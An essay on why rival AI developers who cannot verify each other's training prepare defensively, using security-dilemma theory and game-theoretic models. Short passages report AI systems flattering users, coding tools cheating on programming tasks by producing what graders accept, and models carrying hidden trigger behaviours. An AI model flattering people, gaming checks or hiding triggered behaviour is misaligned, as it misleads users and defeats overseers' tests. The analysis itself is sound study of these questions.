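# Defensive Preparation by AI Developers Who Cannot Verify One Another's Training

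## What rival developers do not know about each other's training

The companies that build the most capable AI systems train them in private. A competitor can buy access to the finished model, read whatever its maker publishes and study satellite images of the maker's data centers, but it cannot watch the training. Governments face much the same limits with companies in other countries. Each developer has to guess whether its rivals are hurrying, skipping safety work or building something they could turn against it, and each prepares in case they are. It may speed up or hide more of its own work. Its rivals then see these preparations and have to guess what they mean.

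### Who the rivals are

A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026 the leaders are American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

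The Chinese field is wider and harder to assess. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain families of models, as do younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Gul points out that outsiders often fail to anticipate new competitors. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field only in June 2026, with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

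Observers also disagree about how far behind the Chinese companies are. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a gap of up to nine months, while *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. The figures differ partly because nine months is the upper end of a forecast, while four months is an estimate for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

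A company's rivals include foreign states as well as other companies. The United States restricts the export of advanced chips, and Ahmed counts those controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, together with a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that frontier companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models and using them more recklessly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in the same volume that private companies lead much of the most advanced work, on timelines that can diverge from their governments' wishes. A foreign government that sees an American company rush out a model may therefore not know whether the company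 is serving national strategy or trying to increase sales.

### How a training run works, and what shows outside

A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves a model. *Compute* means the chips and chip-hours that a developer uses to train and run models.

A model starts out as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and at first it can do nothing useful. The developer gathers text from much of the public internet, along with computer code and other material, more than any staff could read. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make later ones slightly better. By the end, the network has learned grammar, many facts and the common patterns of written reasoning.

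In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming. A checker scores each attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. Brundage expects this stage to take models well past human ability wherever a source of feedback exists.

The developer then uses the model internally. Staff test it, write software with it, and use it to help build the next model. In June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems. Public release comes last, if it happens at all. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding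 software vulnerabilities.

Most of these steps leave little for a rival to find. The programs that collect web pages show up in the logs of the sites they visit, but the logs don't show which pages the developer kept. Pretraining and reinforcement learning happen inside chips, but the equipment that powers and cools the chips is easy to see. *Methodology*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI data centres, lists the features that identify a site from above: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which often lists their number and size. Epoch AI's researchers use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the building sheds, then use the heat to estimate how much power the computers draw, and the power to estimate how many chips are inside.

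The method works fairly well. Six separate estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, fell between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. But it can fail badly. When the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also works across borders. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

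Observers cannot tell from the fans what the computation is for, because the same chips need cooling whether they are pretraining a new model, running reinforcement learning or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a building sometimes cannot establish who uses it or what share of its capacity they use, since developers rent compute under deals that are often secret. Epoch AI also estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%.

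For China the uncertainty is larger. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count gives China more than 24 gigawatts and the United States 56, so China has a bit over two-fifths of the US capacity. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about one-seventh of the US share. Both ratios can be right, because the first compares the electrical capacity of all data centres and the second compares AI computing power, so an American planner could cite either when judging how worried to be.

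### What a rival would want to be sure of

A developer wants assurance about the scale and pace of a rival's training, the care that goes into it, and the aims that the finished model ends up with. Each of these calls for different evidence.

Scale and pace are the easiest to observe. Kreps, who argues that quick and visible progress would be safer than slow and murky progress, assumes that governments and peer companies can follow signals such as benchmark scores and the size of training runs. They can to a degree, but she also notes that meaningful progress sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess. A developer that discovers a better training method gets more out of the same chips, with no change visible from outside its data centres. The amount of work AI does inside a company is also hard to know. In the same June 2026 announcement,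 Anthropic said its engineers were each producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before. Rivals have only Anthropic's word for that, and the volume of code is a poor measure of how fast research moves. These gaps also make it hard to verify a promise to slow down. When Anthropic called that month for an option to slow frontier development, it said, as Scientific American reported, that there would have to be a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed.

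Care includes how long a developer tests a model before release, what it does about the problems it finds, and how well it guards the weights against theft. The public evidence comes mostly from developers themselves, in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Brundage read these reports in 2025 and found that outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He grants that part of the change may be due to companies getting faster at testing with practice. He also blames competition, because known or easily discoverable faults kept reaching the public. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems. These faults are suggestive, but they don't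 show whether haste was the cause.

A developer has a practical reason to care how careful its rivals are. Brundage points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which the company might relax its own safeguards if others relaxed theirs. Under such a policy, a developer that wrongly believes a competitor has lowered its standards can end up lowering its own.

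The aims behind a rival's training are the hardest thing to learn about it. Suppose a government runs its tax office on a foreign company's model, and the model performs well in every test. Officials might still wonder whether the company trained it to favour the company's home country in rare circumstances, or to write a subtle flaw into software for particular customers. Testing the model from outside can only partly reassure them, because a behaviour that appears only under an unusual trigger will not appear in tests that lack the trigger.

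The model may also have tendencies nobody intended. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which isn't always what the developer wanted. Brundage gives the example of systems that produce what they expect a person to accept as a solution to a coding problem, instead of solving it. He adds that researchers struggle to understand how these systems work internally. A developer knows how much compute it used and which tests it ran, and could in principle disclose both. But it may not know what its own model will do in a situation it never tested, so even a developer that wanted to reassure a rival about its model's aims might have no conclusive evidence to offer.

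### Defensive preparation

*Defensive preparation* means taking steps to avoid being harmed or overtaken by a rival, without aiming to harm that rival. A company prepares defensively when it tightens security around its weights after hearing of a theft elsewhere, or when it starts a training run earlier than it would like because it suspects that a competitor has already begun.

Defensive preparation differs from ordinary competition in its motive. A developer may buy chips because demand for its product is high, and it would buy them whatever it believed about its rivals' training. A useful test is to imagine that the developer received complete and convincing assurance that its rivals were keeping to a safe pace and agreed practices. Anything it would then stop doing was defensive preparation, and the rest was competition or ambition. Real decisions usually mix these motives. A new data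 centre, for example, can serve paying customers and also hedge against a surprise from a rival.

Aggression is a step that aims to damage a rival or take what belongs to it, such as wrecking its training run or stealing its weights. Such a step is still aggression when fear motivates it. A state that sabotages a foreign data centre because it fears what the centre will produce may have a defensive motive, but the sabotage is meant to harm the rival, so it falls outside the definition of defensive preparation.

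All of this depends on purpose, which outsiders cannot see. For example, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists hiding and hardening AI facilities among the ways a state can make an attack look unlikely to succeed. Hiding a facility also removes some of the little evidence the other side had.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists have studied this pattern among states since the early years of the Cold War. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others feel less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which in turn makes the first group less secure. In the same year, the historian Herbert Butterfield described something similar in *The Tragic Element in Modern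 International Conflict*. He wrote that wars which combatants blame on a criminal enemy often turn out, long afterwards, to have been a clash of two half-rights caught in a "terrible predicament". Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the definition that most later writers use, which is that a *security dilemma* exists when many of the means by which one state makes itself safer make others less safe. He found that whether the dilemma eases depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack and whether outsiders can tell the two apart.

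Many precautions create no dilemma. Jervis gives the example of window bars, which alarm only burglars. But a driver who buys a large vehicle to survive a crash makes that crash more dangerous for people in small ones. Some of them then buy large vehicles too, and everyone ends up paying more for fuel with little gain in safety, even though nobody wanted to hurt anyone.

In AI, one company might hear a rumour that a competitor has begun an unusually large training run. It might then bring its own run forward, cut testing to make up time, and stop publishing details that could help the competitor. The competitor, which had planned nothing unusual, would see a rush order for chips and a sudden halt in publication, conclude that the first company was racing, and speed up. Kreps argues that AI is especially prone to this because it has no equivalent of a missile count, so each side has to rely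 on assumptions.

The analogy with states is imperfect, because two companies in one country are subject to courts that can punish theft or breach of contract. But neither company can get a court to certify how the other trains its models, and an American company and the Chinese government have no common court. The theory also does not imply that every fear is mistaken. Before the First World War, Britain objected that the new German navy was a weapon against it. Jervis judges that the British were right about this but overlooked that their own fleet, which they needed to keep the shipping lanes open, held German trade and colonies hostage whether they intended it or not.

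A theory about navies is not enough to establish how AI companies behave. Do frontier developers prepare out of fear, or do they race for money and prestige and use their rivals as an excuse? How much do the limits of *verification*, meaning checks on a rival's claims that do not depend on trusting the rival, affect what they do? What would reduce developers' suspicion of one another on terms that companies and governments would accept?

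## Why a developer that wants no conflict still prepares for one

A developer can prefer that everyone train at a safe pace and still start its own next training run early. Game theory offers an explanation. Suppose two developers each choose without seeing the other's choice. Each can *restrain*, which means keeping to a safe pace and agreed practices, or *race*, which means pushing ahead regardless. A developer's payoff is conventionally labeled R (the reward) if both restrain, T (the temptation) if it races alone, P (the punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it restrains alone.

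### Two games

In an *assurance game*, R is higher than T. Each developer wants to restrain if the other does and to race if the other races. Suppose R = 10, T = 7, P = 3 and S = 0. Each cell below gives the developer's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Developer races** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, T is higher than R. Raising T from 7 to 12 turns one game into the other.

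| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Developer races** | 12, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here racing earns the developer 2 points more than restraint if its rival shows restraint, and 3 more if its rival races. Both therefore race, and each gets 3 points instead of the 10 it would get if both showed restraint. Trust would not help, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

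In the assurance game, a developer that was certain its rival would hold back would hold back too. The game is also called the stag hunt, after an example of Rousseau's that Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) recount in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. Two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the term "security dilemma" only for this game, though some writers also use it for the prisoner's dilemma.

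### How sure a developer has to be

Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. On average, restraining is worth qR + (1 − q)S and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraining is at least as good when

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what a developer loses by racing against a rival that restrains, multiplied by the chance of meeting one. The right side is what it loses by restraining against a rival that races, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for q gives the *restraint threshold*, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraining is still the better choice:

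q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the payoffs in the assurance table, both gaps are 3, so the threshold is 3/6, or 0.5. A developer that thinks its rival is 45% likely to show restraint will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 4.8 and restraint has one of 4.5, even though the developer likes mutual restraint best.

Now suppose a mutual race would be more dangerous than either side had thought, and P falls from 3 to 1. The threshold drops to 1/4, so a developer needs less assurance to refrain from racing. In an assurance game, the only reason to race is to avoid being left behind, and racing now leaves a developer just 1 point better off than being left behind, instead of 3. A worse race therefore gives a developer less reason to prepare for one, though it can seem to give more.

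The result depends on S staying at 0. An AI system that escapes its makers' control could harm a company that held back as well as the one that built it. If that danger also lowered S from 0 to −2, the gap between P and S would be 3 again and the threshold would return to 0.5. So a developer that is told a race would be a disaster has to consider whether restraining alone would spare it any of the harm.

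In the prisoner's dilemma the formula gives 3/(−2 + 3), or 300%. No rival can be that trustworthy, so the developer races.

Each side also has to trust the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) consider a player who is known to be peaceful but thinks its opponent is probably aggressive. The peaceful player arms in self-defence. The opponent can predict this, so it arms too, even if it is also peaceful.

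They also make restraint easier by letting one side move first, in view of the other. With the payoffs in the assurance table, a developer that races first cannot expect to race alone, because its rival will see it and race too, so racing is worth 3. Restraining is worth 10 if the rival is willing to reciprocate and 0 if not, so the developer needs to be at least 30% confident that the rival is willing. If the rival mistakes restraint for racing one time in five, and responds by racing, the required confidence rises to 37.5%. Both figures are below the 50% needed when neither side can see the other choose, which is closer to the situation of companies that train their models in private.

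### How fear spreads

The threshold treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed probability, but the rival is making the same calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could end up fighting because each was thinking about the other's fears. The book version, Schelling (1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

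Schelling expected small fears to compound into large ones, but found that calculation alone doesn't have this effect. It either leaves the danger unchanged or makes attack certain. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering such an attack at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each side also had some chance of attacking for no good reason, and both sides knew the odds. If that chance was 20% for each, both could see that holding back was still best, so the risk stayed at 20%. If it was 80%, both attacked at once. His condition for holding back is equivalent to the restraint threshold, which is 0.5 with these payoffs.

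He did find ways that fear can reinforce itself. One is nervousness, where each man's trembling frightens the other. Another is a decision by vote, in which more members favour attacking as the danger seems to grow. The most relevant to AI is an imperfect warning system. A country that becomes more worried about an attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and retaliate when there has been no attack. Its opponent then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. A developer that reacts to rumours of a rival's training run must likewise decide how reliable a rumour has to be before it acts.

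Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that fear can also spread when no player acts by mistake or misreads what the other is doing. In their model, each government knows how costly arming would be for itself but not for the other. A very small share of governments would arm whatever the other did. Governments that are almost as keen would hold back if they were sure the other would too, but they can't be sure, so they arm. That gives slightly less keen governments a reason to arm, and so on. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for both sides to arm for certain, although nearly every government would prefer that neither did.

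A made-up population of developers shows how this can happen. Each developer faces a rival drawn from the same population, and knows its own threshold and the population's mix of thresholds, but not its rival's threshold.

| Share of developers | Confidence they need to restrain | Highest chance that the rival restrains | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Race regardless | – | Race |
| 15% | 95% | 90% | Race |
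| 25% | 80% | 75% | Race |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | Race |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | Race |

Because 10% of developers are committed to racing, the chance of meeting a rival that restrains is at most 90%. Developers who need a 95% chance before they will restrain therefore race too, which lowers the chance to 75%. Each drop leads more developers to race until everybody does, even though 90% of them preferred mutual restraint. Nobody has to see a rival race for this to happen, because each developer can work through these steps before it acts.

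Now suppose that only 4% are committed racers, and the other 6% will restrain at any level of confidence. The chance of meeting a rival that restrains can then be as high as 96%. At that level, developers who need to be 95% confident of a rival's restraint will restrain too, as will all the more trusting ones, and only the 4% race. Changing the motives of 6% of developers has changed the behaviour of 96%. Restraint still isn't guaranteed, because if the developers all expected one another to race, everyone except the committed restrainers would. But it is possible, whereas with 10% committed racers the only possible outcome is racing.

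How far the fear spreads depends on how the cost of arming varies among governments. Baliga and Sjöström express this as a *multiplier condition*. Let c be a government's cost of arming, d its loss if it is caught unarmed, and F(c) the share of governments whose cost is no higher than c. Every government arms if F(c) × d is at least c at every level of cost, meaning that each government's expected loss from being caught unarmed by a more willing one is at least its cost of arming. If few governments have costs just above those of the committed ones, the condition fails and the fear can stop there.

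*The Hobbesian Trap*, a later article by Baliga and Sjöström (2011), allows for governments that would stay unarmed even against an armed opponent, and derives how many governments arm in that case. Suppose the cost of arming varies evenly across governments from 0 to 10, and a government gains 1 by arming when its opponent does not. Then 10% of governments will arm whatever their opponent does. If being caught unarmed means a loss of 5, about 17% arm in total. If the loss is 9, half of them arm, and if it is more than 10, all of them do. The increase comes entirely from the larger loss, since the share that would arm regardless stays at 10%.

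Baliga and Sjöström (2004) also found that the contagion can fail if one side's preferences are public and committed armers are rare enough. In the population with 10% committed racers, suppose everyone knows that a particular company will restrain if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will. The company sees a 90% chance that its rival is not a committed racer. Any such rival knows that the company is willing to restrain, so it restrains too, which justifies the company's confidence. If everyone knew instead that the company needed 95% confidence, both would race. So a developer could sometimes stop a cascade by revealing its own preferences, without learning anything about its rival, but only if it was already fairly trusting.

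Even unenforceable talk can help governments avoid arming. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which moderately tough governments announce that they are hawks, although every government might be expected to call itself peaceful, since all of them want the other side to disarm. The moderately tough governments care most about matching the other side, and a hawkish message lets both sides know what the other will do. If both send one, both hold back, and if only one does, both arm. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments all call themselves doves. Without the moderately tough governments, few members of that group are on the verge of arming, so the peaceful ones can trust each other.

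A developer that wants no conflict can still be cheated by a rival that promises restraint. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed the 1935 naval accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one without meaning to keep it. In their model, talk reduces the danger only when few players would arm no matter what the other side did, and in a prisoner's dilemma it doesn't help at all.

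### When arming is evidence of hostility

A developer that sees a rival order more chips and stop publishing has to decide how much less to trust it. Jervis blamed spirals of suspicion partly on leaders who failed to understand them. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a perfectly rational observer can also become more afraid when the other side arms, and that this fear is sometimes justified.

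The states in Kydd's model are either greedy or interested only in security, and either trusting or fearful of the other side. Each is unsure what the other wants and whether the other trusts it. In the spiral he describes, greedy states and fearful security seekers build weapons, while trusting security seekers can hold back. A state that sees the other side arming therefore knows that the other is either greedy or afraid. To judge which is more likely, it needs some idea of how threatening it looks to the other side.

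How much a rival's expansion should raise a developer's suspicion depends on how likely a peaceful rival would have been to expand too. The size of the change can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its rival is a committed racer, which would certainly expand, and then sees the rival expand. If every peaceful rival would have done the same, out of fear or because its customers wanted more capacity, the expansion is no evidence and the suspicion should stay at 10%. If half of peaceful rivals would have expanded, it should rise to 18%, and if only one in twenty would have, to 69%. With a restraint threshold of 50%, the developer should go on restraining in the first two cases and race in the third.

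A developer sure of its own good intentions may find it hard to imagine that a peaceful rival is afraid of it. It will then underestimate how many peaceful rivals would have expanded, and mistake their fear for greed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply the same formula to errors of observation, using how often a peaceful act looks hostile from outside. A better-informed observer makes fewer of these errors but has more reason to trust what it sees, even when it is mistaken, which is part of why more information does not always lower the risk.

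Not building arms can also be evidence of peaceful intent. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which an arms race or a war would be especially costly, are the most likely to send this signal.

Researchers disagree about how many real conflicts are tragic in this sense, with both sides wanting peace. Kydd later concluded that such conflicts are probably a small proportion, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this conclusion follows from a model in which the players act only once. When the players meet repeatedly, tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even as misperceptions become very rare.

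### Which game AI developers are playing

This assumes that most developers would rather restrain together than race alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states should prefer this for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from a belief held by those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The system would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and it would give whoever ran it enough power to threaten democracy at home. Even the winner might wish that nobody had raced, which puts T below R. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

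Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

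But another of their examples implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% risk that China will build one if it doesn't. They treat both outcomes as equally bad, and accept that the United States would build. On those assumptions, the United States would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The thresholds differ because the earlier payoffs make a race look disastrous, whereas in this example building usually turns out well. People disagree about which game this is largely because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

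*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes that dependence explicit. Let W be the value of winning the race with a controllable system, D the harm if the winner loses control, and d the probability of losing control. If nobody builds, nothing changes, so R is 0. Racing alone is worth (1 − d)W − dD. Once d exceeds W/(W + D), this value falls below 0 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.

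Crossing that point makes restraint possible but not easy. The post assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and that each side is equally likely to win. Under these assumptions, the restraint threshold is (1 − d)W/(dD). If D is nine times W, a developer that puts the risk, d, at 11% needs about 90% confidence in its rival. At a risk of 20% it needs 44%, and at 50% it needs 11%.

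Developers also disagree about the risk. In this model, a developer that puts the risk at 5% races whatever its rivals do, because it believes its own system will probably be safe. A committed racer can therefore have no wish to dominate anyone and still set off a cascade among more worried developers.

The main reply is that the winner takes everything. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He considered any arms-control agreement extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a country can fire back after a nuclear attack but can't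 start building a superintelligence in response to a rival's working one.

The post answers that the cost of losing has no effect on which game the developers are in. That is correct, because neither R nor T includes that cost. But S includes it, so it affects how much assurance the developers need. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good and the risk of losing control is 20%, the threshold rises from 44% to 62%. Ash's argument is therefore a good reason to demand better evidence about a rival, even where it fails to establish a prisoner's dilemma.

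A very large prize weakens the case for assurance more, because it raises T. One commenter on the post suggested that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The post's author conceded that the heads of AI companies might well think that way. Someone for whom W is as large as D would be in a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 50%, and no evidence of a rival's restraint would persuade them to hold back.

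Some formal models build most of the prisoner's dilemma into their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any slowdown for the sake of safety lowers that score, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. The score leaves out the harm an unsafe system might do, which is what would make a country want to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include a catastrophe, and finds that making it more severe doesn't discourage deployment. In that model, waiting doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe, so a player's expected harm from one is the same whether it waits or deploys. That assumption fits a developer whose rival will deploy regardless, but not one whose rival would hold back in return.

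*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to modeling the race as a prisoner's dilemma because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a developer deciding whether to go ahead alone can't assume that its rival will keep holding back. It may race to get T, the payoff for racing alone, and instead get P, the payoff when both race.

Developers may also be in a *deadlock*, where both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind, in which each round pays 2.4 for racing alone (T), 2 for mutual racing (P), 1 for mutual restraint (R) and 0.6 for restraint while the other races (S). A risk of disaster that builds up over the rounds turns the game into a dilemma. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points in total, while two who never do expect 68, reduced by the chance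 that disaster wipes out their gains. Mutual racing is the worse outcome only if that chance exceeds about 13%, so developers that thought it was lower would have no shared interest in slowing down.

A developer's decisions can also belong to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A company might gladly match its rivals' testing standards and still take a lead in capability if it could.

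If T exceeds R, a developer will not restrain itself unless the payoffs change. Schelling compared the problem to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because neither can safely do business until the vault is secure against both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agreements on AI. If inspectors could detect a violation almost at once, a state that broke the agreement would have little time to build a lead before the others resumed racing. That would lower T, perhaps below R. Fast detection would not deter a state that could turn a few hours' head start into a decisive advantage.

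## Defensive measures and how they look to a rival

In Jervis's account, the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on *distinguishability*, which is how well an outsider can tell a protective measure from a threatening one. Together, these two factors give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first is the best protection. | A dilemma remains, but a state's arms add more to its own safety than they take from its neighbour's. |
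| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Aggressors give warning by what they buy. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 was nearer the top left, but only because its leaders believed that attack had a large advantage when the technology of the time favoured defence. Beliefs about AI could have the same effect. A company convinced that the first developer to reach superintelligence wins everything will behave as if it were in the top left, whether or not it is right.

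Alex Ray's *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies the scheme to AI. It treats capabilities (the power to do strategically important things with AI) as attack, and safety (keeping the systems under control and preventing a catastrophe) as defence. Distinguishability then depends on whether outsiders can get credible evidence of how an organisation divides its effort between the two. Ray thinks AI is in the doubly dangerous case, but also calls the analogy weak, partly because safety work can make a better weapon. An army would also want a model that reliably does what its operator intends.

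*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines whether outsiders can tell the military uses of 24 technologies from their civilian ones. This is easier when the military version looks different, is developed differently, is found in different places, or when conversion takes a long time. A battleship has guns and armour that no cargo ship carries. Spacecraft are much harder to judge. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check.

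AI does poorly on all of these counts. The same chips and training methods can serve a hospital or an army, and a model may need only new instructions to switch from one to the other. Vaynman and Volpe also consider how widely a society uses a technology, because inspecting a widespread technology exposes many unrelated secrets. They describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where technologies are widespread and their military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and they expect AI to fall into it. They suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. Focusing on actions is also useful for assessing developers' precautions, some of which leave much better evidence of their purpose than others.

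### Security and secrecy

Securing model weights is similar to Jervis's example of window bars. It protects against theft without harming a rival that never meant to steal anything.

When a company stops publishing its methods, or tells only a few employees what a training run is for, it hides this information from thieves and worried competitors alike. Competitors then can't tell whether it is guarding a careful project or concealing a reckless one. A developer could protect the weights and training recipe while publishing roughly how large a run was and how long it tested the result. Those details would be of little use to a thief. Publishing them would be weak evidence of a defensive purpose, because schedules have commercial value and a harmless company might keep them private too.

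Openness can also alarm a rival. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, warns that when Chinese developers publish their models' weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. It adds that these developers now seem to be withholding their best models. So American rivals see a Chinese company as irresponsible if it publishes its weights, but have more trouble assessing it if it doesn't.

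### Refusing to sell to a rival

Anthropic already refused to sell to customers in China. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The company argued that Chinese law can force businesses to share data or help the intelligence services, even if their staff object. It also feared that these companies' foreign subsidiaries would use Claude for military work or to train competing models. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), this was the first time a major US AI company had publicly barred customers because of foreign ownership, and the change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

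The ban guards against misuse and copying. It also denies Chinese companies a tool that their competitors use to write software, and it prevents Chinese researchers from testing the model, which is one of the few ways an outsider can study it. Because the rule depends on ownership, a Chinese-owned company cannot earn an exemption by behaving well. Anthropic bases the rule on ownership because it worries about what the Chinese government could later compel a well-behaved company to do. But the company learns nothing from the ban about what it should do differently. Exceptions that barely weaken security, such as supervised access for foreign safety testers, would make the protective purpose easier to believe.

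It is also unclear how well such barriers work. A report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described by ASIS International, found that Chinese users kept access to American models through resellers and other intermediaries after the developers tightened their controls.

### The distillation dispute

Companies routinely train one of their own models on another's outputs, for example by using their largest model to train a cheaper one. The dispute is over doing this with a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

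A distiller can collect a model's answers as training data, or have the model grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic said DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Distillation is hard to detect from a single request. One of Anthropic's examples asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might do. The company became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

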